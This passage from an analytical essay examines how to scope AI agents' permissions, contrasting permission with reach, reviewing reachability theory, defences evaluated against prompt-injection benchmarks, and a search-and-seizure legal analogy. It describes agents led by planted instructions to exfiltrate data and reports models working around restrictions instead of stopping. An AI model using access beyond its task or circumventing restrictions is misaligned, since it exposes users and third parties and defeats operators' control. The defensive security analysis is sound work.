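Scenarios like these have a right answer because the researchers built them that way. In ordinary work, it may be unclear which permissions a task needs until the agent is well into it. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the agent receives its permissions, since it may discover a resource only by examining earlier results. The initial permissions must let the agent explore without allowing every action that exploration might lead it to consider.

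A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. The repository agent might fix its bug by changing a shared library, which requires write access to a second repository. Or it might work around the bug inside the first repository, but it would then need to read a private log to see what goes wrong. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so least privilege alone does not settle which plan is better. Someone has to judge whether writing to the library is worse than reading the log.

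If the estimate is too narrow, the agent therefore stops or asks for more, and if it is too broad, a planted instruction can exploit access the agent didn't need. In practice, permissions are usually too broad. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows were over-privileged. The first figure probably exaggerates the excess, because people keep some permissions for emergencies. But the second suggests that operators seldom trim permissions even for workflows whose steps they know beforehand, where trimming is easier than it is for an agent whose actions they have to predict.

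One response is to wait for a plan before granting any permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, which selects permissions to cover an agent's proposed plan, and Conseca, which derives its rules only from context that a designer has marked as trusted. Without this restriction, a system that read a stranger's comment while estimating what a task needs might count the stranger's request as part of the task. But the trusted text may not mention the library that contains the fault, and then an agent that follows the text strictly will get stuck.

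Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small baseline of access and letting it borrow more for a limited time, within bounds that its owner sets. Each loan draws on a budget. In their illustration, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9, and a multiplier raises the amount drawn as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of permissions. The agent sees the amount for each option before it chooses.

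In Parkinson and colleagues' example of a failing build, read access to the code costs 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together cost 12. An agent that reads first and asks for write access only when it is ready to make the repair spends 93 units. If it asked for both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would spend 240. These numbers come from a simulation meant to illustrate the proposal, and Parkinson and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether models would respond to prices. Instructions had only a weak effect in Yang and colleagues' study, which is a reason to doubt that models would. The budget would still limit an agent that ignored the prices, because software outside the model enforces it.

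The proposal also tries to reduce the number of permission prompts. In a simulated attack, an agent asks for access to private repositories one at a time until the budget cannot cover a ninth. The owner then receives a single request covering 22 repositories, which looks much odder than 22 separate prompts would. But by then the agent already has read access to eight.

Stricter limits cause more wrong refusals. Under one of Parkinson and colleagues' rules, an agent that has handled both untrusted text and private data cannot write anything public in the same session. This prevents the theft of private code, but it also stops a developer from moving some of that code into a public repository unless the owner approves an exception or a trusted process cleans the material first. Users who meet many such refusals are likely to approve broad access to get their work done.

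More precise permissions also take more work to specify. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people make errors when they must translate their idea of protection into a very different language, and someone who wants a bug fixed does not normally think in terms of resource trees. Janus, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, applies a user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. This saves effort on routine calls, but a badly written rule could let the same mistake through many times unnoticed.

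Tests of these systems need to count wrong refusals as well as blocked attacks, because otherwise a system that refused every call would get a perfect score for security. Iyer and Babu measure how often the agent can see the tool it needs next, and how many tasks fail because the agent never sees a tool that it needed and could have been authorised to use.

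## Reach in a computer system: what an agent can actually access

Permission systems check an agent's requests against what its operator has granted, but the agent's reach may extend far beyond those grants. Security researchers often call this reach "authority". They have studied how to determine it since the 1970s and have proved that no single method works for every possible set of rules.

### Permission and authority

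*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a thesis on secure programming, defines permission as what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority covers all the effects the program can cause, including those it causes through other programs. In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to a Unix system's password file. A second program, Bob, lacks that permission but has permission to send Alice messages, and Alice writes whatever Bob requests. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. If Alice stopped acting on Bob's messages, Bob would lose that authority, although neither program's permissions would have changed.

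In Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a mailing-list thread about these two words, Alan Karp gives an everyday example. Only a web server and its administrator have permission to read the file that contains a home page, but the server shows the file's contents to anyone who visits the page. Someone who looked only at the permissions might wrongly think the file was a safe place for secrets.

Miller wrote in the same thread that permission never exceeds authority. This follows from his use of "permission" to mean a direct ability to use something. If a permission is instead an entry in a system's rules, an agent can have a permission it can't use. For example, an operator might grant an agent access to a database on a network that the agent's machine can't connect to. A list of permissions can therefore overstate what an agent can access as well as understate it.

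Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority. They illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives cp two file names. Since cp has to open whatever files the user names, it needs access to all the user's files. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell opens the two files and passes them to cat. On ordinary systems cat still runs with all the user's access, but it would work equally well with only those two files.

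Whether the repository agent has permission to read the forgotten storage key depends on which system's rules one checks. The operator never listed the key, but the laptop's operating system lets every program under the user's account read the file that contains it, and the storage service gives access to anyone who presents it. Each system enforces its own rules correctly, yet the agent can still get into an account nobody meant it to access. For this reason, Miller and Shapiro treat permission as relative to a particular system of rules, and authority as the same whichever system one starts from.

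### Building the set step by step

An agent's reach includes what it can access directly, whatever that gives access to, and so on until nothing new is added. Each item should specify both a resource and an operation, because reading a resource and writing to it can give access to different things. For example, reading a build script shows an agent what the script does, while changing it may let the agent use any password that the build server supplies when it runs the script.

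In symbols, let A₀ be the set of accesses the agent has directly, and let G(A) be everything that the accesses in a set A make possible. Then

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ G(Aₖ)

and the agent's reach is the first Aₖ for which Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ. G applies to the whole set at once because some steps need two things together, such as an encrypted file and its password. If there are N possible accesses altogether, at most N rounds can add something, so the procedure always stops.

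For the repository agent, suppose also that a build server runs scripts from the repository and that a backup in the storage account contains a database password.

| Round | New access | What gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | GitHub tools, shell, memory, email tool | The operator's set-up |
| 1 | All files open to the user's account, including the storage key | The shell |
| 1 | Whatever the build server can access | Changing a build script |
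| 2 | The cloud-storage account | The storage key |
| 3 | The database | The password in the backup |
| 4 | Nothing | |

The operator chose only what is in round 0. Someone reading the agent's permissions would not see that it can reach the database, because the agent finds the password only after going through the shell, the key and the backup.

The result depends on what G includes. The email tool lets the agent write to a colleague who can change the payroll. If the colleague would do whatever the agent asked, the payroll is within the agent's reach, just as the password file is within Bob's. If everyone the agent might persuade counts this way, its reach soon covers most of the company.

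Miller describes two ways to set a limit on such indirect access. The first assumes that every program passes on everything it can. If no chain of permissions leads to a resource under that assumption, the agent cannot reach it; otherwise, it might. The second considers what some programs are known to do, which gives a tighter limit. If a tool server only ever returns public web pages, for example, its access to private ones doesn't extend the agent's reach. The tighter limit holds only if programs behave as assumed, which is hard to rely on with a language model that reads text from strangers. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their limits for a small programming language in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

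For security, the reliable "no" is the more useful answer. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains how to get that answer in a system where programs can interact only through capabilities they hold. If no path connects a group of programs to an outsider, the group cannot pass access to that outsider, because a program with no connection to another cannot create one without help from something already connected to both.

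Such answers are rarely available on an ordinary laptop. Unix file permissions are an example of what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, which a program uses without selecting it. Every program that the repository agent starts from its shell begins with access to all the user's files, and it is hard to list everything the program can reach from there.

### What a computer can work out

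Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a computer could check in advance where access might spread. They thought users should at least be able to tell whether giving someone a right could lead to further leaks. An operator about to give an agent a token faces the same question.

Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. A command may first test whether certain rights are present, and may then add or delete rights, or create or destroy users and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read the file. A starting table is unsafe for a particular right if some sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that did not contain it.

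Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly for every set of commands and every starting table. They showed that a permission table can simulate any Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a program in the table, each symbol becomes a right, and each move of the machine becomes a command. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no program can predict whether this will happen for every Turing machine.

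The result means that nobody can build a universal checker for permission systems, but it may still be possible to determine a particular agent's reach. Harrison and colleagues stressed that people could still prove individual systems safe, or find methods for restricted kinds of system. Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often take the theorem to mean that reach can never be calculated, when it shows that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make the calculation impossible.

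If no command can create anything, the question becomes decidable, but deciding it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Harrison and colleagues also found a method for systems in which every command makes a single change. They thought such systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the original paper's analysis of how hard this restricted case is.

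The step-by-step construction avoids these difficulties because it starts from a fixed list of resources and never removes an access it has added. Ignoring deletions can make the answer too large but never too small, because commands in the 1976 model test only whether a right is present, so an extra right can't block a later step. The fixed list is the more serious restriction, because an agent may create new tokens or helper agents that are not on it.

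The take-grant model allows for new objects and is still easy to analyse. It represents a system as a graph whose arrows are labelled with rights. A program with the "take" right over another can acquire any right that the other holds, and a program with the "grant" right over another can pass it any right of its own. Programs can also create objects and give up rights. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter on computer security, reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose security a computer could decide in time proportional to the system's size, so checking even a large company's accounts would be feasible.

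Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, wanted proofs because simple protection rules "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways", which informal arguments often miss. The storage key fits their model well, since whoever can read it can take all the rights it carries. Their model does not fit a rule requiring two managers to approve an access. An analyst could leave the approvals out, but the result would then include accesses that the managers would have refused.

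People who design permission systems for agents can choose rules that are easy to analyse. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, does this for installable agent skills. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, and Bhardwaj proves that it can never acquire more than their "transitive closure", the set formed by repeatedly adding whatever those capabilities lead to. The proof assumes an environment in which programs can get access only through capabilities, and an ordinary shell is not one. This limit also offers little protection against a skill that declares a need for the shell. On a benchmark of 540 skills, half of them malicious, Bhardwaj's tool raised no false alarms, but its scores imply that it missed about 20 of the 270 malicious skills.

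For most operators, drawing the graph is harder than analysing it. Parkinson and colleagues propose software that issues an agent's credentials and tracks its access, and their guarantees assume that everything the agent does passes through this software. They call this their most demanding assumption, because tools may contain their own credentials and tool servers may keep old tokens. If nobody has recorded the file with the storage key, even a correct program will report that the agent cannot reach the storage account.

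### Counting the repository agent's reach

The repository agent's token works in 25 repositories. With the kind of broad token that Parkinson and colleagues describe, an agent can use about 40 GitHub tools, 16 of which can write. If each tool works in each repository, the agent has

40 × 25 = 1,000

combinations of a tool and a repository, and 16 × 25 = 400 of them can write. To fix the bug it needs three: reading a file, editing a file and proposing the change, all in one repository. That is 0.3% of the total.

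The operator could reduce the number by limiting the repositories, the tools or both.

| Tools | Repositories | Combinations | Able to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 16 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Either limit alone removes more than 90% of the combinations, but the two leave different risks. An agent with 40 tools and one repository could do a lot of damage to the project it is working on, while an agent with three tools and 25 repositories could still read the private code in the 24 it isn't working on.

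The 1,000 combinations don't include the storage account, because its key is unrelated to GitHub. Suppose the account holds 10,000 files and the key, which is in a file the user has forgotten, lets its holder read, replace or delete each one. That adds 30,000 combinations, about 97% of the new total. Limiting the GitHub token would not remove any of them. The operator would have to delete the key, move it to where the agent can't read it, or confine the shell.

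The shell also weakens the limit on tools. If the GitHub token is in a file that the shell can read, the agent can write a program that sends requests to GitHub directly. It can then do whatever the token allows, even if the operator has hidden 37 of the 40 tools.

These figures are rough. The number of tools changes between versions of the software, and some tools may search many repositories at once or act on none. The user may have permission only to read some of the 25 repositories, in which case fewer than 400 combinations allow writing. Two tools may do the same thing in different ways. The count also gives every combination equal weight, although posting a comment is much less serious than overwriting a year's work. The 30,000 storage combinations might involve only old holiday photographs or include the only copy of a customer database. A count can show that an agent has far more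 access than it needs, but it is a poor measure of the harm the agent could do.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Even an exact list of what an agent can access may miss some dangers, because it covers each permission separately. Suppose an agent is allowed to read confidential documents and to email people outside the company. Each permission may be reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent send the documents out. Doing so gives the recipient access to the documents without giving the agent access to anything new.

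Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a check called composition closure. The operator lists combinations of actions that may not occur in the same session, and software outside the model checks each request against the agent's earlier actions. For the repository agent, one forbidden pair might be reading a private repository and writing to a public one. After the agent reads private code, the software blocks it from commenting on a public issue. Because a rule about pairs ignores order, it would also stop an agent that had already posted a harmless comment from reading private code. Muruaga's system can use ordered sequences where the order matters.

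The restrictions also carry over when one agent delegates work to another. Muruaga describes an agent's scope by its permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D and forbidden combinations X. When two scopes combine, the result is

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

so a helper keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes but is subject to the prohibitions in either. Ordinary attenuation would narrow the permissions without adding the prohibitions.

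Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's intended tool call right after an agent's first legitimate one, so that the result did not depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks and attacks, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four subject areas. The system also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases in another benchmark, InjecAgent. These scores partly follow from the design, since the software refuses any combination on the list.

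Attacks that destroy or alter data are harder to catch this way, because they may need only one action. Muruaga therefore also compared each action with the user's advance statement of the task. The success rate of destruction attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. The system also lowered agents' utility scores on AgentDojo, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

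Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the software handles requests one at a time. Completing the list is difficult because forty tools form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and someone has to decide which are dangerous. Muruaga reduces the number by grouping tools into types of action, but rules for broad types may also block harmless work. The proof also covers only a single session, so an agent could get round a restriction by saving private text in its memory and publishing it in a later session.

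Several agents can combine their permissions too. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first may be able to influence the second, either by writing to something the second reads or by communicating with it directly. Parisel treats direct communication as allowing influence in both directions, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the answer, which may contain planted instructions.

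An arrow also requires the two agents' permissions to be far enough apart in the organisation. For actions on two different resources, Parisel defines the distance as

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. D is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both of them, with the whole company at depth 0. Suppose the repository agent can write to an engineering repository, and a deployment agent can read both that repository and some finance records. The repository and the finance records have only the company as a whole in common, so D is 0, and with F at 1.35 the distance is 0.675. If the deployment agent could read only engineering repositories, D would be 1 and the distance about 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, the graph would have an arrow between the agents only in the first case.

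An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. If the deployment agent can change the company's website, that change counts towards the repository agent's effective autonomy, even though the repository agent has no permission to make it. Parisel presents this as a measure of exposure and does not claim that one agent can control the other. The deployment agent might, for instance, reject any code that a person hasn't approved.

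This analysis finds connections that a review of one agent at a time would miss, but its use of organisational distance is questionable. Two agents in the same department may be a dangerous pair if one reads customer records and the other sends email to outsiders. The formula gives them a small distance, so a high threshold could leave them unconnected. A lower threshold would connect them, but also many pairs that pose no risk.

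### Reach and ability

Reach also depends on the agent's skill. A weak model might overlook the storage key or fail to write a program that uses it, while a stronger one might get into the account in a minute. The operator could therefore extend the agent's reach by switching to the stronger model, without changing any permissions.

Miller and Shapiro allow for this in their model. They describe access to data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited", because a program that can work out a private key has the key. What a program can do therefore depends partly on what it can feasibly know or compute. A more skilled agent will be no better at guessing a long, properly random key, but it may be better at finding a copy left in a file, guessing a weak password or discovering a flaw in a program.

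In the step-by-step construction, an agent's ability affects G, the rule for what each access leads to. If one model can do everything that another can, and both start with the same permissions, its reach is at least as large. An operator's estimate of reach from last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's. The operator could instead assume that the agent will manage every step that is technically possible, much as some courts assume that a handcuffed person can still do a good deal. An estimate made that way would not depend on the model, but the operator could not complete it, because nobody knows all the flaws in a laptop's software.

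An agent may also be able to get around a restriction without doing so. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

Some agents can write new tools for themselves or install skills. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that lets an agent do this without gaining further access to existing resources. The agent's list of tools determines what it can request, but the software carries out only the requests allowed by a separate set of capabilities. If the repository agent wrote itself a tool for deleting files in the storage account, the software would still refuse the deletion unless the agent held a capability for that account. In Zhang's main tests, unauthorised effects and wrong refusals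 were both 0 out of 119.

A design like this can stop an agent from extending its reach by writing tools, as long as every action goes through the software. Zhang says it is not a secure sandbox, and that a refusal shows only that the software blocked that request. An agent skilled enough to find another route to the storage account could still get in, even if its capabilities have not changed.

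## Whose reach counts: the agent as officer or as arrestee

A police officer making an arrest in a bedroom can reach every drawer in it, but *Chimel* lets him open only those from which the arrestee might take a weapon or evidence. Applying the test to an AI agent therefore requires deciding whether the agent corresponds to the officer or to the arrestee. Either choice is an analogy and needs its own justification.

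### The reversed rule

The "immediate control" test limits a search to what the arrestee could reach. Letting an AI agent access whatever it can reach would be the simplest way to adapt the test, but would reverse it by using the searcher's reach instead, as if officers could open any drawer they happened to be standing beside. The Supreme Court objected to a similar power in *Chimel*, quoting Judge Learned Hand's view that letting officers arrest a man at home and then "rummage at will among his papers" was indistinguishable from what they might do under a general warrant. General warrants were open-ended orders to search, and resentment of them helped speed the movement for American independence.

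Many agents nevertheless run this way by default. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to online services, reports in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that agents often impersonate their users, for instance by operating a browser, and that outside services cannot detect this. *AI Identity* (2026) traces the problem partly to OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving one program access to an account held elsewhere, whose design assumes human users. Unless the standard is changed, an agent must either replay its user's token or hold a fixed key with far too much access. Surapani and colleagues also cite research showing that tool servers frequently run with broad access to the machine that hosts them.

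This is a convenient default, but as a rule it would mean that an agent could never exceed its permissions, because anything it managed to do would count as permitted. Its permissions would also grow with its skill, whereas a police officer does not gain the right to open a safe by learning to pick locks. A repository agent able to use the forgotten storage key, for example, would be allowed into the storage account.

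Zhou and Zhang set out a condition that helps to locate the mistake. Let P be the effects that an approved policy permits, and E the effects that the system's credentials and checks leave possible. In simplified form, the condition is

E ⊆ P

In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential for sending mail to anyone. The agent can then also write to Bob, so E is larger than P. The operator can fix this by narrowing the credential or adding a check on the recipient. Widening P to include Bob would also satisfy the formula, and the reversed rule always widens P in this way.

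Outsiders have some reason to treat an agent's reach as authority. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, discuss apparent authority, the legal doctrine that a person can be bound by a representative's actions if others reasonably believed the person had authorised them. A website that receives a valid login can hardly check with the user about every click. But the doctrine determines who is liable to the outsider afterwards, and a user may have to pay for a purchase that the agent was not permitted to make. South and colleagues are also uncertain how these rules will apply to AI agents. They would rather let the website check what the user authorised than have it rely on appearances.

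### The agent as officer

In the first sound mapping, the agent is the officer and its task is the arrest. An arrest gives police a reason to search, and that reason also limits how far they may search. A task likewise gives an agent a reason to open some files, and the question is which ones.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), decided a year before *Chimel*, shows how the reason for a search limits it. Martin McFadden, a plain-clothes detective in Cleveland, watched two men, Terry and Chilton, take turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about 24 times. He suspected that they were planning a robbery. After they joined a third man, Katz, he approached and asked their names. They mumbled something, and he patted down Terry's clothes and felt a pistol in his overcoat, then found a revolver on Chilton. He felt nothing like a weapon on Katz, so he never put his hands under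 Katz's outer clothes.

The Court upheld the search, although McFadden lacked the probable cause needed for an arrest. It asked whether he had good reason to act, and whether what he did was "reasonably related in scope" to that reason. He feared that the men were armed, so he could feel for weapons but could not look for evidence. An officer making an arrest may search the same pockets more thoroughly, because he also has to prevent the destruction of evidence. Katz and McFadden could both reach everything in Katz's pockets, but McFadden was not allowed to search most of it. In a companion case, *Sibron*, the Court rejected a search in which an officer thrust his hand into a suspect's pocket to look for narcotics and found them.

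If the repository agent is the officer, its task justifies reading the code that contains the bug, editing it and proposing the change. It does not justify opening private code in an unrelated repository, even though the agent's token works there. If an error message shows that the fault lies in a shared library, the agent has a reason to ask for access to that library. The agent's own reach plays no part in setting these limits, so this mapping keeps the principle behind *Chimel*, that scope depends on justification, but not the reach test.

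Agents whose task is protective are an exception. Suppose an intruder has broken into a company's network and the company sends an agent to look for damage. The agent may need to examine everything the intruder could have reached, much as an officer examines what an arrestee could reach. The scope of the agent's access then depends on the intruder's reach rather than its own.

Researchers who write about delegated authority take a similar view of where an agent's access comes from. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that recent research has converged on delegated authority as the central element of an agent's identity. South and colleagues propose a delegation token, signed by the user, that identifies both the user and the agent. It can also specify the agent's goal, the limits on its access and when the delegation expires. A service can use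 the token to recognise that it is dealing with an agent and to check what the user authorised, which it cannot do from a login that the agent shares with its user.

The delegation token resembles a warrant more than an arrest, since someone writes down the scope beforehand. This is an advantage because few agents will ever have their individual file accesses reviewed, whereas a judge later reviewed the decision McFadden had to make on the spot.

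### The agent as arrestee

In the second valid mapping, the operator is the officer and the agent is the arrestee. The agent's reach is a measure of danger, which the operator uses to decide how much to inspect, lock or disconnect. It does not give the agent permission to use anything.

The repository agent can reach a database through the storage key, so on this mapping the operator's precautions have to cover the database. An operator who thinks only about the task would overlook it, because fixing the bug doesn't involve the database. The two dangers in *Chimel* also have rough equivalents. Credentials are somewhat like weapons, since the agent can use them to do harm elsewhere, and logs of the agent's actions are evidence that it might be able to delete. If the agent can change those logs through the shell, the operator should keep a copy somewhere else.

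Just as officers can take a suspect's bag without opening it, an operator can often cut off access without reading anything. *AI Identity* describes vaults that store credentials and give programs only a reference to them. In Zhou and Zhang's SUDP system, a custodian holds the credentials, checks that the user has approved a particular operation, and carries it out itself. If the storage key were in such a vault, with no copy left on the laptop, the agent could not read it, and nobody would have had to look through the files in the storage account.

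The comparison fails because the two restraints differ in how long they last and what they must allow. A handcuffed suspect only has to wait, but the agent still has a bug to fix, so the operator can't secure it completely. The operator has to decide which of the agent's powers to leave in place, and can use the first mapping to do so.

This mapping also affects how to test an agent. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as what the agent did. A repository agent that fixed the bug without touching the storage account would pass a test of its behaviour, but it could still get into the account on its next task.

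### From justification to scope

Both mappings follow from one argument:

1. A power to search, or to open other people's things, should go no further than its justification.
2. In *Chimel*, the justification is the danger that an arrestee will get hold of a weapon or destroy evidence. The danger extends as far as the arrestee can reach, so the search may extend that far too.
3. What justifies an agent's access is its task. The access should therefore extend only as far as the task requires, which is least privilege.
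4. What justifies an operator's precautions is the harm that the agent could do. They should therefore extend as far as the agent can reach.

If J stands for the accesses that the task justifies, the third step requires P ⊆ J, so that the policy permits nothing the task doesn't justify. The fourth leads the operator to reduce what is possible until E ⊆ P. Together they give

E ⊆ P ⊆ J

An operator who follows the reversed rule starts from E and sets P equal to it, without ever considering J.

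The cases support the first premise well. *Terry* required the scope of a search to be "strictly tied to and justified by" the circumstances that permitted it, and *Chimel* repeated those words. In *Gant*, the majority rejected a reading of *Belton* that would "untether the rule from the justifications". A footnote in *Chimel* adds that one lawful intrusion on someone's privacy does not automatically permit others. By analogy, an agent's permission to edit one file does not justify giving it access to the whole folder.

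But the law does not apply the premise case by case in every kind of search. Under *Robinson*, the search of an arrested person is automatic, which seems to be a counterexample. The usual defence is that the dangers are common enough in arrests to justify a general rule. Operators can make a similar judgement. For example, an operator might let every coding agent read a project's public documentation without checking each time whether it needs to, because the access is often useful and almost never harmful. The premise is best understood as applying to rules as well as single decisions, and a rule needs a stronger justification when the errors it leads to are more serious.

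The step from "justified" to "needed" also requires a slight qualification. *Terry* required a search to be reasonably related to its purpose, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder's principle allows only the least access that will complete the job. The Court remarked that McFadden had confined himself to what was "minimally necessary", but it did not make that the test. The cases therefore support a somewhat looser limit than strict least privilege. For an agent, the stricter limit is usually preferable, since text from a stranger can cause the agent to use any spare access against the user.

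The third premise is the most disputable. A user who wants an assistant that is ready for any task may reasonably prefer granting broad access once to specifying it for each task. If the files all belong to the user, the user can consent to having them opened. Broad access is then justified by consent and convenience instead of by the task. In that case, least privilege is advice about risk, and the user wrongs nobody by ignoring it. The premise is much stronger when the files belong to someone else.

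The justification for access should also come from the task, not from the agent's chosen plan. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare a report. In one, the agent processes approved records locally. In the other, it retrieves a broader set of data and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may require every permission the agent requests, but if the first would produce an equally good report, the task doesn't justify the extra access.

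### Observing reach and guessing need

One objection is that an operator can observe an agent's reach but has to guess what its task will need. An example from Christodorescu and colleagues supports the second point. A user asks an agent to summarise a GitLab issue, and the agent finds that the issue depends on another and decides to summarise both. The user probably wanted this, but nobody could have inferred it from the original request.

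The first half of the objection is weaker. Reach is an estimate too, as the forgotten storage key shows. Underestimating reach is also harder to notice than underestimating need, because nothing may seem wrong until the agent does damage.

Reach would be a poor measure of what an agent may do even if it were perfectly observable. How far a police officer's arm extends is easy to measure, but it doesn't help decide which drawers he may open. When need is uncertain, the law requires reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Terry* that an officer does not have to be certain that a suspect is armed, but must point to "specific and articulable facts" that would persuade a reasonable person. A hunch is not enough. Similarly, an agent that asks for access to another repository could have to identify the error message that led there. A request in a stranger's comment would not count as such a reason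 merely because the agent had read it.

McFadden also began with a small intrusion and went further only when he felt a gun. Zhou and Zhang propose a similar approach for agents. The operator first authorises limited exploration, and the agent uses what it learns to look for a plan that fits within its existing permissions. It asks for more permissions only if no adequate plan fits within those it has. This reduces the guesswork, although the exploration may expose private material.

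South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate the user's instructions into precise rules. For example, if a user writes that the agent can use the folders for one project but not those with financial records, the model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user checks before it takes effect. The researchers admit that users may miss errors in the translation, and that an attacker might trick the model into writing a policy that is too broad. But ordinary software enforces the finished rules, so the rules still limit the agent even if someone later deceives it.

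### Inspecting one's own software

A second objection is that an agent's operator needs no justification for inspecting it. Police need one because the person they search has rights against them. A company that reads its own program's logs or deletes its memory does not ordinarily intrude on the program's privacy.

This is largely correct, and it changes the second mapping. In *Chimel*, the arrestee's reach limits the officers' powers. The agent's reach does little to limit the operator, and mainly shows which things need precautions most urgently. The operator may still check a folder that the agent cannot get to, or lock more than seems necessary.

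The objection fails when the inspection exposes people's private information. An agent's memory may contain a colleague's messages, and a company that runs an agent for its customers may find their private requests in its logs. Owning the software does not entitle the company to read everything those people wrote. It does need a reason to look, and containing the agent justifies looking only where the agent could do harm. Even there, it is often enough to block the agent's access to the material without reading it.

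### Other people's data

In most arrests, the person whose reach sets the limit also has the most obvious privacy interest in the things nearby. The limit can protect others too, such as Chimel's wife, whom the officers told to open her drawers. In the repository example, the agent has the reach, but the privacy interests belong to colleagues with code in the other repositories and to customers whose details are in the database. It is fair to ask whether a test built around an arrestee's privacy can help protect them.

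The reach test does little to protect people whose information is in the files, because it measures what an agent can open without showing whose information it is. The argument from justification protects them better. A user can consent to exposing their own files but generally cannot consent for a customer. Without that consent, the agent needs another justification for reading customer records, and fixing a date-handling bug does not provide one. Surapani and colleagues place the people described by the data in the same layer of their model as the user who gives the instructions. Both are sources of authority, and the consent of either can limit what the agent may do.

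South and colleagues describe a telemedicine portal where a doctor's agent logs in with basic credentials. The portal assumes the agent has all the doctor's abilities and gives it access to all patient records. Their concern is that the agent works only with text, so it overlooks a specialist's video assessment and gives the doctor an incomplete diagnosis. But the example also shows how a login can extend an agent's access to the records of patients who had no say in it. A doctor's access to a patient's record normally depends on caring for that patient. An agent working on one patient's diagnosis has no such reason to open other patients' records.

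Many agents send the contents of the files they read to a model on another company's servers, and Zhou and Zhang count this as a disclosure. The agent may also store the text in its memory or repeat it to a stranger after a prompt injection. Perhaps nobody's privacy suffers when the program reading the file runs entirely on the user's laptop and keeps nothing, and no person ever learns what the file contained.

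South and colleagues draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the appropriateness of a flow of information depends on the norms of the setting it comes from, including who may share what with whom and on what conditions. Patients expect a doctor to discuss their test results with a specialist but not with an employer. South and colleagues suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and personal use, so that services could refuse an attempt to fill in a personal form with information from work documents. The separate credentials would prevent this even if the assistant could reach both the documents and the form and its user were entitled to open both.

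## What a reachability limit captures and misses: tools and files

An operator who treats an agent like an arrestee decides which files and tools need precautions by checking what the agent can reach. This is a good way to find a forgotten key or a tool that nobody needs, but a poor way to decide which files the agent should open. It also doesn't help when a task needs something the agent can't reach.

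### Seven items under three tests

Suppose the repository agent is still working on its date bug, and its tools include one that deletes repositories. The repository is private, and a developer once saved real customer records in it as test data. A design document that explains the date format is in a colleague's online drive, which the agent can't open. The operator lets the agent use its email tool to tell the user when it has finished.

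A reachability limit requires the operator to inspect, lock or remove whatever the agent can reach, while least privilege gives the agent only what the repair needs. In the last column of the table, the agent has a capability that lets it read and edit files in one repository and propose changes there, instead of the broad GitHub token. The operator leaves the shell and the email tool unchanged.

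| Item | Reachability limit | Least privilege | Capability for one repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with the bug | Within reach: keep a copy | Allow reading and editing | Allows both |
| Unused tool that deletes repositories | Within reach: remove it | Refuse | Does not allow it |
| Other 24 repositories | Within reach: narrow the token | Refuse | Does not allow them |
| Cloud key in the home directory | Within reach: move or delete it | Refuse, if anyone knows it is there | No effect, since the shell can still read it |
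| Customer records in the needed repository | Within reach, like every other file there | Refuse, unless the bug involves them | Allows reading and editing |
| Design document the agent can't open | Out of reach: no precaution | Allow, if its owner agrees | No effect |
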